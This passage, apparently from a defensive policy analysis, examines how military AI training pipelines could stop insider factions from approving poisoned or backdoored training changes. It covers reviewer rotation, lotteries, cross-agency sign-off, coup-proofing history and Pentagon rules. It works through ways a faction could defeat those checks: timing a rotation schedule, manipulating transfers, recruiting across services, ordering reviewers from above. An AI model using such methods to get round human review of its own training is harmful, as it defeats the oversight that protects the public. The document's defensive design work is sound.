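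A smaller faction can improve its odds by controlling who is available. Suppose it has six members in the pool of 40, and an ally who manages the duty roster sends 20 honest reviewers on a training course. The faction's chance of getting both seats rises from 1.9% to 7.9%. An auditor can look for this in the record of past pools, which shows who was missing whenever a particular author submitted a change. He could also require someone outside the office to approve large changes to the pool. But he would have trouble spotting a faction that adds one well-qualified friend a year.

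The statistical check fails in the same situation. Chalendard and colleagues point out that their method works only if some inspectors are more willing to cheat than others. If a manager had organized all the inspectors into one cartel, brokers wouldn't have cared who got their declarations. The pairings would have looked random, so the test would not have detected the collusion.

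## Rotation of reviewers

Rotation means moving reviewers to other posts or partners after a set time. This limits how long a pair works together, but it doesn't prevent people from arranging the pairing. Random assignment stops people from arranging who reviews a change, but it may leave the same 40 people in the pool for ten years. An office can use both methods by drawing each change's reviewers by lot from a pool whose members leave after two or three years.

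A reviewer who trades approvals does a favour now because he expects one later, so he has less reason to do it if his partner is about to leave. In strict theory, a known leaving date should prevent the deal. Neither partner gains by doing a favour in the last week, so neither has a reason to do one in the week before, and so on back to the first week. But people seldom reason that far ahead. If the leaving date is uncertain, a fairly short future together is enough to keep a deal going. In the earlier example of a 40-person lottery, δ had to be at least 0.83. If δ is the chance that two colleagues will still be working together next week, they need to expect only about five more weeks together, so moving people every year or two would still leave them a reason to trade weekly favours.

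Rotation may help more by forcing colluders to recruit new partners, since each new colleague might report them. If one approach in ten leads to a report, someone who needs a new partner every year has a 59% chance of going five years unreported, compared with 90% for someone who can keep their first partner.

### Bribery games with changing partners

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of federal staff in posts prone to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, one player could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to another player acting as an official. The experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid both players 36 talers, and a harmful one, which paid the briber 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the other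 16 participants. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their winnings.

Abbink gave 54 people a randomly drawn partner in every round and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together. The average bribe offered was 1.65 talers with changing partners and 2.93 with fixed ones. Officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds with changing partners and 43.3% with fixed ones. The difference was partly because officials with changing partners received smaller bribes, but they were also less likely to return the favour after receiving one. The fixed pairs engaged in bribery even though they knew that the game would end after 30 rounds, which in theory should have prevented it entirely.

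These are large effects, but the players got a new partner every round, which is closer to choosing reviewers by lottery than to posting them for two years. The players also couldn't recognize anyone they had met before, whereas colleagues can. The experiment paired a briber with an official, so it is better evidence about the relationship between an author and a reviewer than about the one between two reviewers.

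In later experiments, rotation consistently made officials less willing to collude, but its effect on the people who bribe them varied. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners. The Germans who played firms seem to have expected this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes. The change was not statistically significant among the Chinese firms. Bühren's explanation involves social norms, particularly *guanxi*, lasting ties of trust and mutual obligation. A briber who expects people to honour such norms may trust an official he has never dealt with.

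*The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an official who took a bribe committed to returning the favour. Rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of harmful decisions, but firms offered bribes just as often. If authors and reviewers behave the same way, authors will keep approaching reviewers after rotation begins, so the office needs an easy way for reviewers to report the approaches they turn down.

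Unlike the other experiments, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), which modified Abbink's game, found less bribery without rotation than with it. The number of rounds between rotations made no difference, so the experiment does not help identify the best interval.

None of these games had two people checking the same work. Shen, Betz and Ortmann (2014), in *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting*, came closer. Their 198 participants played in groups of nine. A firm reported its emissions and could bribe a verifier to hide a false figure, and a regulator then decided whether to check. Rotating only the verifiers had no significant effect on how often false reports succeeded. Rotating only the regulators reduced it, and rotating both reduced it most, by about twice the estimated effect of rotating verifiers alone. Shen and colleagues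 think the firm and the verifier feared an unfamiliar regulator. There were only five or six groups in each version, so the smaller effects may be real too. Still, an office that can rotate only one of its two reviewers should probably choose the one who signs last.

### Auditors who hand over their clients

Rotation has a longer record in auditing. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand it to another partner, usually at the same firm, after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the audit regulator to study these handovers from 2008 to 2014. The data covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory handovers, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audits got worse as partners stayed longer, and little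 sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audits took more hours after a handover, presumably because the new partner had to learn the client's business.

CFO Dive reported that Whited and colleagues examined 171 handovers between 2003 and 2019 and also found no material improvement. They found some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely in the first year or years after a handover. If new reviewers of training data also miss more at first, a faction would have a better chance of getting its change past them just after a handover.

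Other studies found more favourable results. Xiao and Qin (2024), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation and earnings informativeness in the bond market*, found that bond investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings in the years just after a new partner took over, perhaps because they trusted the figures more. *Mandatory Partner Rotation and Audit Quality*, which uses data from one large audit firm, reports better audits in the year of rotation, but only in the firm's larger offices. Larger offices presumably have more suitable successors to choose from, and the number of successors would matter just as much in a specialty with five qualified reviewers.

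Most audit partners are probably not colluding with their clients, so in most audits rotation has no collusion to stop. These studies are therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of rotation than of how well it stops collusion.

Replacing the whole audit firm breaks more ties and loses more knowledge. In a survey by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, 79% of the larger audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies that responded thought that changing firms made a failed audit more likely in the first years after the change. TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024) reports that nearly all the larger firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%. Audit firms had an interest in giving these answers, because rotation would make them lose clients.

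### Moving customs officers

Customs services rotate staff because officers and traders at a small border post get to know each other well. Much of the field evidence appears in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a literature review from the anti-corruption research centre U4. Moldova's customs service moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. After it replaced 80% of the staff in the city of Cahul, it reported collecting more revenue there in one week than in the previous month. In Kenya, 70% of 107 people who worked in customs agreed that rotation had increased revenue.

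The Moldovan figure comes from the service that ordered the moves, and the Kenyan one is only opinion. Abbink also points out that governments usually act against bribery after a scandal, when officials are being careful anyway. The customs evidence is less convincing than the Italian and Indian studies of auditors chosen at random.

Rotation may also shift corruption to people who don't move. U4 describes an economic model by Bayar in which befriending every new officer is no longer worthwhile for each trader, so a broker does it once and sells the connection to many clients. Corruption can then increase, though Bayar argues that frequent enough moves would discourage the broker too. In a training pipeline, the broker might be a supplier's liaison manager who has known every reviewer for ten years. An office that rotates reviewers should therefore check who introduces them to the authors.

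### Compulsory leave

Banks use a much shorter kind of rotation. American bank regulators have long advised them to keep employees in sensitive posts away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year while someone else does the job. This can expose fraud, because many frauds need daily attention. A trader who is hiding losses has to renew false trades and answer questions about them, and a stand-in may notice discrepancies in the records. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken hardly any holiday the year before.

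A poisoned dataset, by contrast, needs no further work from the reviewer who approved it once the model has learned from it. Compulsory leave would therefore work less well in a training pipeline unless the stand-in also rereads old approvals. In the office of 40 described earlier, where each person writes 60 changes a year and two colleagues review each one, a reviewer handles 120 changes a year. A stand-in who rereads 30 of them at random has a 25% chance of opening one particular bad change, and may not recognize it. If the reviewer has traded ten approvals, the chance of opening at least one of them is 95%.

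When a reviewer is absent, the office should choose the stand-in by lot and suspend the absent reviewer's access so that he can't keep working from home. It can also look for authors who hold back changes until a particular reviewer returns.

### How long a reviewer should stay

Rotation intervals vary widely. According to U4, Singapore limits civil servants to ten years in a post, five years is the most common period in the European Union, and Ukraine planned to change the staff of its mobile anti-corruption customs units every month. Some people in Kenya's wildlife service thought three years was long enough for corrupt local ties to form. Nobody seems to have shown which interval works best.

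The minimum term depends on how long the work takes to learn. A reviewer has to know what a supplier's data normally looks like and which odd results have innocent explanations, and much of this isn't in any manual. If learning a system takes six months, learners do half the reviewing with a one-year term, a quarter with a two-year term and a tenth with a five-year term. The Air Force's rule that both people must be able to detect a wrong step would disqualify many of those learners. A newcomer could shadow the outgoing reviewer before signing anything. Gipper and colleagues found that audit firms do this before a change of lead partner. However, shadowing also gives a corrupt reviewer several months to recruit his successor.

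Staggered moves limit how long two people work together without replacing both at once. Suppose that only five people, A to E, understand the code that scores a model's answers during training, and two of them review every change to it. Each serves for a year, and one of the two leaves every six months:

| Year | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B and C |
| 2 | C and D | D and E |
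| 3 | E and A | A and C |
| 4 | C and E | E and B |
| 5 | B and D | D and A |

Each of the ten possible pairs works together once, for six months, and the cycle then starts again with A and B. If A already knows the system at the start, one reviewer always has at least six months' recent experience. With n seats and evenly staggered terms of T months, two people overlap for at most T(n − 1)/n months per term. A desk with four seats would need eight-month terms to keep the overlap to six months, which are very short for work that takes six months to learn.

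### Waiting for the right month

A faction can exploit the schedule because it is known in advance. If B and D belong to a faction, they know in the first year that they will hold both seats in January of the fifth year, so they can wait until then and approve whatever they like for six months. Under a lottery among the five, they would have a 10% chance of getting both seats for any one change, and an honest colleague would see most of their attempts.

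Keeping the order secret won't help much, since B and D will notice when their turn together begins. The order can also leak. U4 cites a case in Mexico in which a secretary in the customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organized criminal groups.

A better arrangement is to fill one seat from the schedule and draw the other by lot for each change. When B has the scheduled seat, the chance of drawing D is one in four, so the two can never count on reviewing a change together. All five reviewers would have to stay familiar with the code even when they were not on the schedule, which takes more of their time but preserves some of the knowledge that rotation would otherwise lose.

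### When the faction controls transfers

Whoever controls rotation can use it as a pretext for removing people. U4 cites a warning that corrupt seniors can use transfers to punish subordinates who resist them, and its examples suggest the danger is real. In a study of the Turkish national police, most respondents thought their superiors often applied rotation unfairly. One admitted asking a doctor for a false health report to avoid a move he believed was political. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then became more corrupt, partly to recover the money.

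The director in the earlier example can order any of his 40 reviewers to sign, except six who would refuse and report him. The lottery gives a 28% chance that at least one of the six will review a given change. He could lower that chance to 15% by transferring three of them and replacing them with people who obey, and each transfer would look routine.

The office can make this harder by fixing each term in advance and requiring someone outside the chain of command to approve any early move or extension. Extensions matter as much as early moves because a faction wants to keep its own people in place. An auditor could also check whether reviewers who refuse changes tend to leave sooner than others. Assigning posts by lottery would make it harder for officers to buy them or for superiors to give them as rewards.

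Rotating reviewers doesn't weaken the orders of a superior who stays in place, so superiors have to rotate too. U4 reports that agencies in Estonia and Lithuania made relocation compulsory only for high-ranking officials, while Poland and Bulgaria exempted those officials. The Estonian and Lithuanian approach makes more sense for an office worried that superiors will order reviewers to collude, although a new director may belong to the same faction as the old one.

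### Transfers that spread a faction

Rotation can move a faction's members into offices where it had none. According to U4, rotation failed in Serbia in the 1990s because corrupt customs networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. Several rounds of rotation also failed to stop corruption in a customs division in Shenzhen, China, which had copied the bribery practices of other divisions.

The effect of rotation on a faction depends on whether its members recruit. Suppose a faction has six members in an office of 40 people, and transfers scatter them across four offices of that size, two with two members each and two with one each. The chance that the faction gets both seats in a single draw falls from 1.9% to 0.13% in the offices with two members and to zero in those with one. But if the transferred members recruit until each office has six, the chance returns to 1.9%, now in four offices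 instead of one.

After a transfer, people who only trade favours may not bother to rebuild their group, because approaching new colleagues is risky and the reward is small. Committed members of a political faction are more likely to try. The personnel office should therefore avoid sending several people from a suspect office to the same place, and it shouldn't treat a transfer as a substitute for an investigation.

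### Officers who already move

Armed forces routinely move officers to new posts every few years, so a military reviewer would often leave before a rotation schedule required it. These moves break up local arrangements, such as when a captain who has been trading approvals with a colleague leaves for another base. Some governments that fear coups move commanders much more often, which makes their forces less effective in battle.

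Rotation between commands does much less to separate a reviewer from his service than from his old command. He has the same academy classmates after the move, and many of the same senior officers can still affect his promotion. Each posting also introduces him to more people, so after 15 years he may have friends in half a dozen commands. Serving in separate commands did not break up Hanahoe, a secret group of South Korean army officers. U4 cites a similar hypothesis about customs, that corrupt relationships are harder to break through rotation when they are based on family, friendship or community.

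Friends can also favour each other without making a deal. In *Friend or foe*, Zheng, Schram and Doğan observed corruption based on social ties in a laboratory experiment, but bribery replaced it once participants could pay bribes. An officer who moves to a new review office may find a classmate there whom they already trust. The office can check academy years and past postings before it pairs two reviewers, but a small service may have trouble finding two qualified officers with no such connection.

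Military postings don't move the suppliers' engineers, who make most of the changes and would review many of them. A supplier could rotate its own reviewers between teams, but they can quit if they dislike the new work. U4 cites research in which people moved to a post of equal rank were less satisfied and left more often than those promoted into a new one. An engineer who leaves one supplier may well join another that sells to the same Pentagon office.

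## Approvers from separate services and agencies

An officer who rotates between commands stays in the same service. Cross-organization approval requires people from different organizations to approve a change, such as the Army and the Navy, or a military service and an intelligence agency. All of these organizations still answer to the president.

The Army and the Navy each recruit, promote and command their own people. Factions tend to grow through these channels, because a general promotes officers he trusts and they bring in their friends. One faction should therefore seldom control people in both services. If every training change needs approval from both services, an Army faction has to win over a naval reviewer whose career does not depend on it.

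Suppose that one in ten colleagues in the same service would report a faction's attempt to recruit them, compared with one in three strangers in another service. If everyone who doesn't report the attempt agrees to join, the faction has a 73% chance of recruiting three colleagues without being reported, but only a 30% chance of recruiting three strangers.

Orders to sign are also less dangerous when reviewers have separate commanders. In the earlier example, a 2% chance that a shared commander would order both reviewers to sign raised the risk of two bad signatures from 0.25% to 2.2%. If the reviewers have different commanders, each with an independent 2% chance of joining a faction, the risk falls to about 0.5%.

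The services mostly manage their officers' careers separately. However, American officers have generally had to serve in a joint post, alongside people from other services, before becoming generals or admirals, so the most senior officers know each other fairly well. It is much less certain that officers with separate careers belong to separate factions.

### Two regulators who would both take a bribe

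*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) makes a formal case for separation that doesn't assume any regulator is honest. In its model, splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can give each less opportunity to collude with the firm they regulate. Competition between the regulators also makes collusion easier to prevent.

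In an invented example, a supplier sells the government a dataset with two flaws. It earns $140,000 if nobody reports either flaw, $40,000 if one is reported and nothing if both are. A single inspector checks for both and finds only the first. Hiding it is worth $100,000 to the supplier, so the government has to offer the inspector at least that much to report it. If he finds both, the government has to offer at least $140,000.

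Now suppose two inspectors check for one flaw each, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding the first flaw is worth $100,000 to the supplier if the second stays hidden, but only $40,000 if the second is reported. An inspector who wants to be sure the supplier will pay him can't ask for more than $40,000. A reward of $40,000 is therefore enough to keep him honest, and the government pays at most $80,000 in total.

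Laffont and Martimort write that the theoretical result holds only if the regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. A bolder inspector in the example could ask for $100,000 and get it whenever the second flaw stayed hidden. He would gain by gambling if he thought the chance of that was above 40%, while two inspectors who shared their findings wouldn't have to gamble.

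The example more directly supports having organizations check different things, such as one agency checking the data and another the scoring code, than having two organizations sign the same file. It also involves people motivated by money, so it doesn't cover reviewers who share a faction's aim.

### Separate custody of nuclear weapons

The United States at first kept its atomic bombs and its bombers in different organizations. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the bombs, while the armed forces had the aircraft. President Truman turned down the military's request for custody in 1948. During the Korean War he gave the Air Force nine nuclear cores, and President Eisenhower later transferred most of the stockpile to the armed forces.

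The division may have been weaker than it looked. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1948, described it many years later in an interview book, *Strategic Air Warfare* (Kohn and Harahan, 1988). A civilian agency owned the bombs, but LeMay's troops guarded them. He intended to take the bombs if an attack destroyed Washington, so he sent someone to talk to the man who held the key. The man raised no objection, and LeMay believed they had an understanding. This is one general's memory of a plan he never carried out. But if he remembered it correctly, one conversation was enough to get around the separation, because both men thought the country's survival might depend on it.

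NATO's dual-key missiles divided control between two governments. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer had a key to launch the missile, and an American officer had another to arm its warhead. Neither could order the other to turn a key, and they had no common superior.

Elsewhere in NATO, the separation depended on very few people. In 1960, Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, toured bases in Europe with members of a congressional committee. He recalled seeing aircraft with German markings, loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO's forces, so that someone who overpowered the sentry would still need the code. A similar lock on a computing cluster could block any training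 run that lacked a digital signature from each organization. The cluster's administrators would have to have no way to switch it off.

In the Soviet Union, a special directorate of the defence ministry stored and maintained nuclear warheads, while the services operated the missiles and aircraft. Accounts differ on how long the KGB, the security service, also helped to guard the warheads. The KGB had its own counterintelligence officers inside the armed forces to watch them. But in August 1991, the defence minister, the KGB chairman and the interior minister all joined the committee that tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, although the three organizations they led could have checked one another. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

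There is no publicly known case of anyone colluding across these divisions to steal or fire a nuclear weapon. That is reassuring, but very few people have probably tried. A bomb is also easier to account for than a poisoned dataset, because a custodian can count the bombs each morning.

### Political officers who share command

Some armies have put two chains of command in the same unit. From 1918 the Bolsheviks paired their military commanders, many of whom had served the tsar, with political commissars who had to sign an order to make it valid. The commander answered to the army and the commissar to the Communist Party. Stalin gave commanders sole authority again in 1942 because sharing it hurt the army in battle.

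China's armed forces still use a version of the system. A commander and a political commissar of equal standing lead each larger unit, and a party committee makes its major decisions. This resembles cross-organization approval more than warhead custody does, because both officers have a say in the same decisions. But the two officers are less separate, because they live and work together for years and both chains of command lead to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces.

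In October 2025, China's defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission and the former head of its political work department, which manages the commissars. The announcement suggests that the leadership had lost confidence in people at the top of both chains at once. It doesn't establish that commanders and commissars had colluded, and outsiders can't easily check the accusations.

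| Arrangement | One side controlled | The other side controlled | Common superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early American custody | Atomic Energy Commission: bombs | Armed forces: aircraft | President |
| Thor missiles in Britain | United States: warhead key | Britain: launch key | None |
| Soviet warhead custody | Special directorate: warheads | Services: missiles and aircraft | Defence minister |
| Chinese political officers | Commander: military chain | Commissar: party chain | Central Military Commission |

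### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon already requires several offices to approve some weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The rule is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out who has to approve, which happens at two points:

- before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
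- before the weapon goes into use, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman.

This approval process separates the people who want to build or buy a weapon from those responsible for policy and from the uniformed military. Two of the three officials are the same at both reviews, so a faction that had recruited them would need only one more person for each. All of them answer to the secretary of defense. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of a waiver.

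The review also covers only weapons, so a planning or logistics model would never reach these officials, whatever loyalties someone had trained into it. If machine learning changes how a covered weapon operates, the weapon has to be tested and evaluated again, but that requirement doesn't include new approval from the three officials. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, so at least until then there was no record of how well the approvers checked one another.

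The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems the officials review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what the term means. Anyone who could describe a system as something other than an autonomous weapon would avoid the review without persuading any of the approvers.

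In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rapid update could weaken the safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. The deadline passed on September 3. Two weeks after that, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still referred to the 2023 directive as the rule, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

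The same presidential memorandum could matter more for training pipelines because it calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's engineers would write the change and a government office would have to accept it, a simple form of cross-organization approval. But the memorandum doesn't specify which office would approve the change, how many people would have to sign or what they would need to see.

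Other recent Pentagon policies may leave fewer separate judgements. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. They also have to use one another's existing clearances and test results to speed up approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a new version in November. Reusing reviews and tests saves time on honest work, but if the Navy's reviewer relies on the Army's tests, a faction that can falsify those tests may get both services' approval.

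Hegseth also wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command, with a path to it created by October 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that another memo had set near-term deadlines for the work. The command is still a proposal, and the services would probably still do most of the buying. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own career fields and the authority to run operational tests. If Army and Navy reviewers both moved into it, their common superior might be a four-star commander instead of the secretary, and one office could influence both their promotions.

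### Whether rival forces stop coups

Rulers who fear their armies often create a force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or an armed police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Its history is the closest thing to a test of whether a faction in one armed organization can take over another.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Iraq and Syria had repeated coups until about 1970, then went decades without a successful one. Each of the three regimes built a second armed force that could fight disloyal army units near the capital, along with several security agencies that watched the army and each other. The regimes also gave important posts to relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects. Because all three regimes survived, we can't tell from these cases how much the rival forces contributed, as opposed to family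 ties, money or fear.

The family ties also made the separation dangerous in Syria. President Hafez al-Assad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a force that protected the regime and acted as a check on the army. In 1984, after the president had fallen ill, Rifaat moved his troops into Damascus in an apparent bid for power. Someone then had to check the Defence Companies as well.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined new data on security forces in many countries over time with 16 case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival security forces. But those rulers didn't face fewer attempts, according to Hamilton College, where she teaches.

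She also investigated why the attempts failed. Rival forces might make it harder for plotters in different organizations to coordinate. They might also give some soldiers a reason to resist, because a new regime could disband or demote a force that had protected the old one. In her cases, resistance mattered more than difficulty coordinating. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that 12 of the 16 coup attempts she examined in her later book failed. Sixteen cases can help explain how coups fail, but they are too few to estimate how often coups fail.

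This result counts against the argument from separate careers, which rests on the assumption that the main difficulty is getting people in different organizations to work together. If De Bruin is right, a separate organization helps more when its members would lose something if the faction won. Reviewers with nothing at stake may just sign, even if they come from a separate agency, but a reviewer whose agency would be bypassed by a captured planning model has a reason to refuse, much like the opposed reviewers described earlier.

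The finding about coup attempts suggests that factions would still try to get changes through, and separation may even provoke some attempts. Rival forces can cause resentment in the regular military and lead to new coups, and they make a failed coup more likely to turn into civil war, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), a summary of De Bruin's book. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats military retaliation as a serious risk and timing as essential. An office would probably meet less resistance if it brought in outside approvers before anyone depended on the old arrangement.

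A coup researcher who reviewed the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, thought that rival forces don't prevent coups very well, based on his own earlier work as well as hers. He also wanted to see whether the result for coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. Even if it does, resistance is easier for AI training reviewers, who can stop a change by refusing to sign, than for soldiers, who have to risk their lives within a few hours. But a coup is easier to recognize than poisoned data, because soldiers can see tanks in the street.

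### An Italian lodge with members in every service

In March 1981, Italian police searched properties belonging to Licio Gelli, a businessman who ran a secret Masonic lodge called Propaganda Due, or P2. They found a list of 962 names, including the heads of the intelligence services, about 50 generals and admirals from the army, the navy, the air force and the two militarized police forces, and several dozen politicians. The prime minister resigned within weeks, and parliament later banned secret associations of this kind.

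The people on the list worked for organizations with separate recruitment, promotion and command. A review panel with one person each from the army, military intelligence and the finance police would have looked independent, but all three could have been in the lodge. Their shared membership could also have helped them make deals and get orders carried out, because members could do each other favours and some of them commanded thousands of people.

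How much the lodge controlled is still disputed. A parliamentary inquiry led by Tina Anselmi judged the membership list authentic and described P2 as a hidden centre of power, but some people on the list denied being members. Many members probably joined for contacts and promotion and did not want to overthrow the government. Gelli had a written plan to gain influence over parties, newspapers and unions, but a Rome court acquitted leading members of political conspiracy in 1994. The case is therefore good evidence that a secret network can extend across services, but weaker evidence that all its members would have acted together.

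### The Turkish coup attempt of 2016

On the night of July 15, 2016, Turkish officers seized bridges, bombed the parliament in Ankara and took the chief of the general staff hostage. Participants came from the army, air force, navy and gendarmerie (a militarized police force). More than 250 people died. The general staff counted 8,651 military participants, about 1.5% of the armed forces.

The Turkish government blames the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric who lived in the United States until his death in 2024. It says they spent decades placing members in the armed forces, police and courts, and that civilians outside the chain of command directed the officers. Gülen denied any part in it. The British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2017 that some of his followers had been involved, but that the evidence against the movement's leadership was inconclusive.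 Some scholars think officers with other motives joined too. The confessions are hard to assess because human rights organizations reported that the police had tortured detainees.

An earlier case suggests how a network in one organization could open up posts in another. In 2012 a Turkish court convicted more than 300 officers of having planned a coup in 2003. Some of the documents supposedly written in 2003 used a typeface that Microsoft didn't release to the public until 2007, and the courts later overturned the convictions. Many observers blame Gülen's followers in the police and the judiciary for the false evidence. Whoever produced it, the trials removed hundreds of officers and let others take their places. A faction could use investigators in one agency to remove an honest reviewer in another.

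The coup failed in ways that fit De Bruin's findings. Most of the army stayed out of it, the police fought back, and the commander of the army in Istanbul publicly opposed the plotters. The plotters came from several services but controlled none of them. That isn't enough to defeat the rest of those services in a fight, but getting past a two-person rule might take only one sympathetic reviewer in each of two services.

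### Four organizations with ten reviewers each

Suppose that 40 reviewers work in four organizations, with ten in each, and that six of the 40 belong to a faction. The office draws two reviewers at random but allows only pairs from different organizations. That leaves 600 of the 780 possible pairs. The chance that the faction gets both seats depends on where its members work:

| Faction members in the four organizations | Pairs that give it both seats | Chance in one draw |
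|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 600 | 0% |
| 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5 of 600 | 0.8% |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 9 of 600 | 1.5% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 13 of 600 | 2.2% |
| Any split, with no restriction on pairs | 15 of 780 | 1.9% |

If the whole faction works in one organization, it can never get both seats. If it has three members in each of two organizations, the restriction helps only a little. If it has members in all four, the restriction makes things slightly worse than an unrestricted draw, because only two of the 180 same-organization pairs that the office excludes consist of two faction members, and the other 178 include at least one honest reviewer.

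If the faction's members were scattered at random among the 40 reviewers, the chance would average 1.9% with or without the restriction. The restriction helps only when a faction's members cluster in one organization. A clique of Army officers who served under the same general probably would, but a lodge like P2 or a political movement that recruits across the whole state might not.

The risk is higher if an office always takes one reviewer from the Army and one from the Navy. A faction with three members in each would get both seats 9% of the time, because nine of the 100 possible pairs would be its members. It could also learn which two organizations supply the reviewers and concentrate its recruiting there. Also choosing the organizations at random would remove this advantage, as long as reviewers from all four are qualified to check the change.

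The office could also require one signature from each of the four organizations. A faction with 2, 2, 1 and 1 members in them would then get all four seats only 0.04% of the time, and a faction with no members in one of the organizations never would. But the first faction would get at least one seat 48% of the time, which would let it block nearly half of all attempts to remove a backdoor.

These figures assume that nobody can give orders across organizations, which is true of a colonel but not of the secretary of defense.

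### The superior of both organizations

In the earlier example, two reviewers with separate commanders both sign a bad change about 0.5% of the time. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the secretary, who is above both commanders, wants the change and orders them to get it approved. If the commanders obey, the risk rises to about 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from the secretary. A third reviewer from another organization under the same secretary would lower the total only to about 1.0%.

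Most of a secretary's orders are lawful, and reviewers should not block those. Problems arise when an order is unlawful or reviewers can't tell what it is for. A secretary who expects a refusal can avoid giving the order by replacing the head of the reluctant organization, transferring the reviewer's post to another office, or having a deputy waive the review.

A president can do the same to several organizations at once. On one evening in February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy and the vice chief of the Air Force. Hegseth also said he was looking for new top lawyers for the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose offices advise commanders on whether an order is lawful. The president has wide legal power over such appointments, and using it is not evidence of a plot. But reviewers in all three services could see that they might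 lose their jobs for refusing, and that belonging to separate services wouldn't protect them. In the example, adding more services and agencies under the same secretary can never bring the risk below 1%.

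## Approvers from other branches of government and from outside it

If the president or someone acting for him leads the faction, at least one approver has to be someone the president can't give orders to or dismiss. In the last example, two reviewers from separate services both signed a bad change about 1.5% of the time. Suppose a third approver works outside the executive branch and has a 5% chance of approving a bad change, whatever the secretary wants. The chance that all three sign then falls to about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. Even if the secretary could pressure this outsider into signing 30% of the time, it would be only about 0.3%.

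Approvers could be legislators, judges, members of independent agencies or private evaluators. In the United States, the people who are hardest for the president to dismiss mostly lack the power to stop a training change.

### What Congress can't approve

The Supreme Court has ruled that Congress, the obvious check on a president, can't keep a vote on individual executive decisions. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The immigration service suspended his deportation, and the House of Representatives overruled it under a law that let either chamber do so. The Court struck down this power, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A law that let the armed services committees reject training changes would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

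Congress can't give the job to an official it controls either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a budget law under which the comptroller general, who runs the Government Accountability Office, determined spending cuts that the president then had to make. Because Congress could remove the comptroller general, the Court held that he couldn't perform this executive task. His office can audit a military training pipeline, but its auditors probably couldn't sign as one of its approvers.

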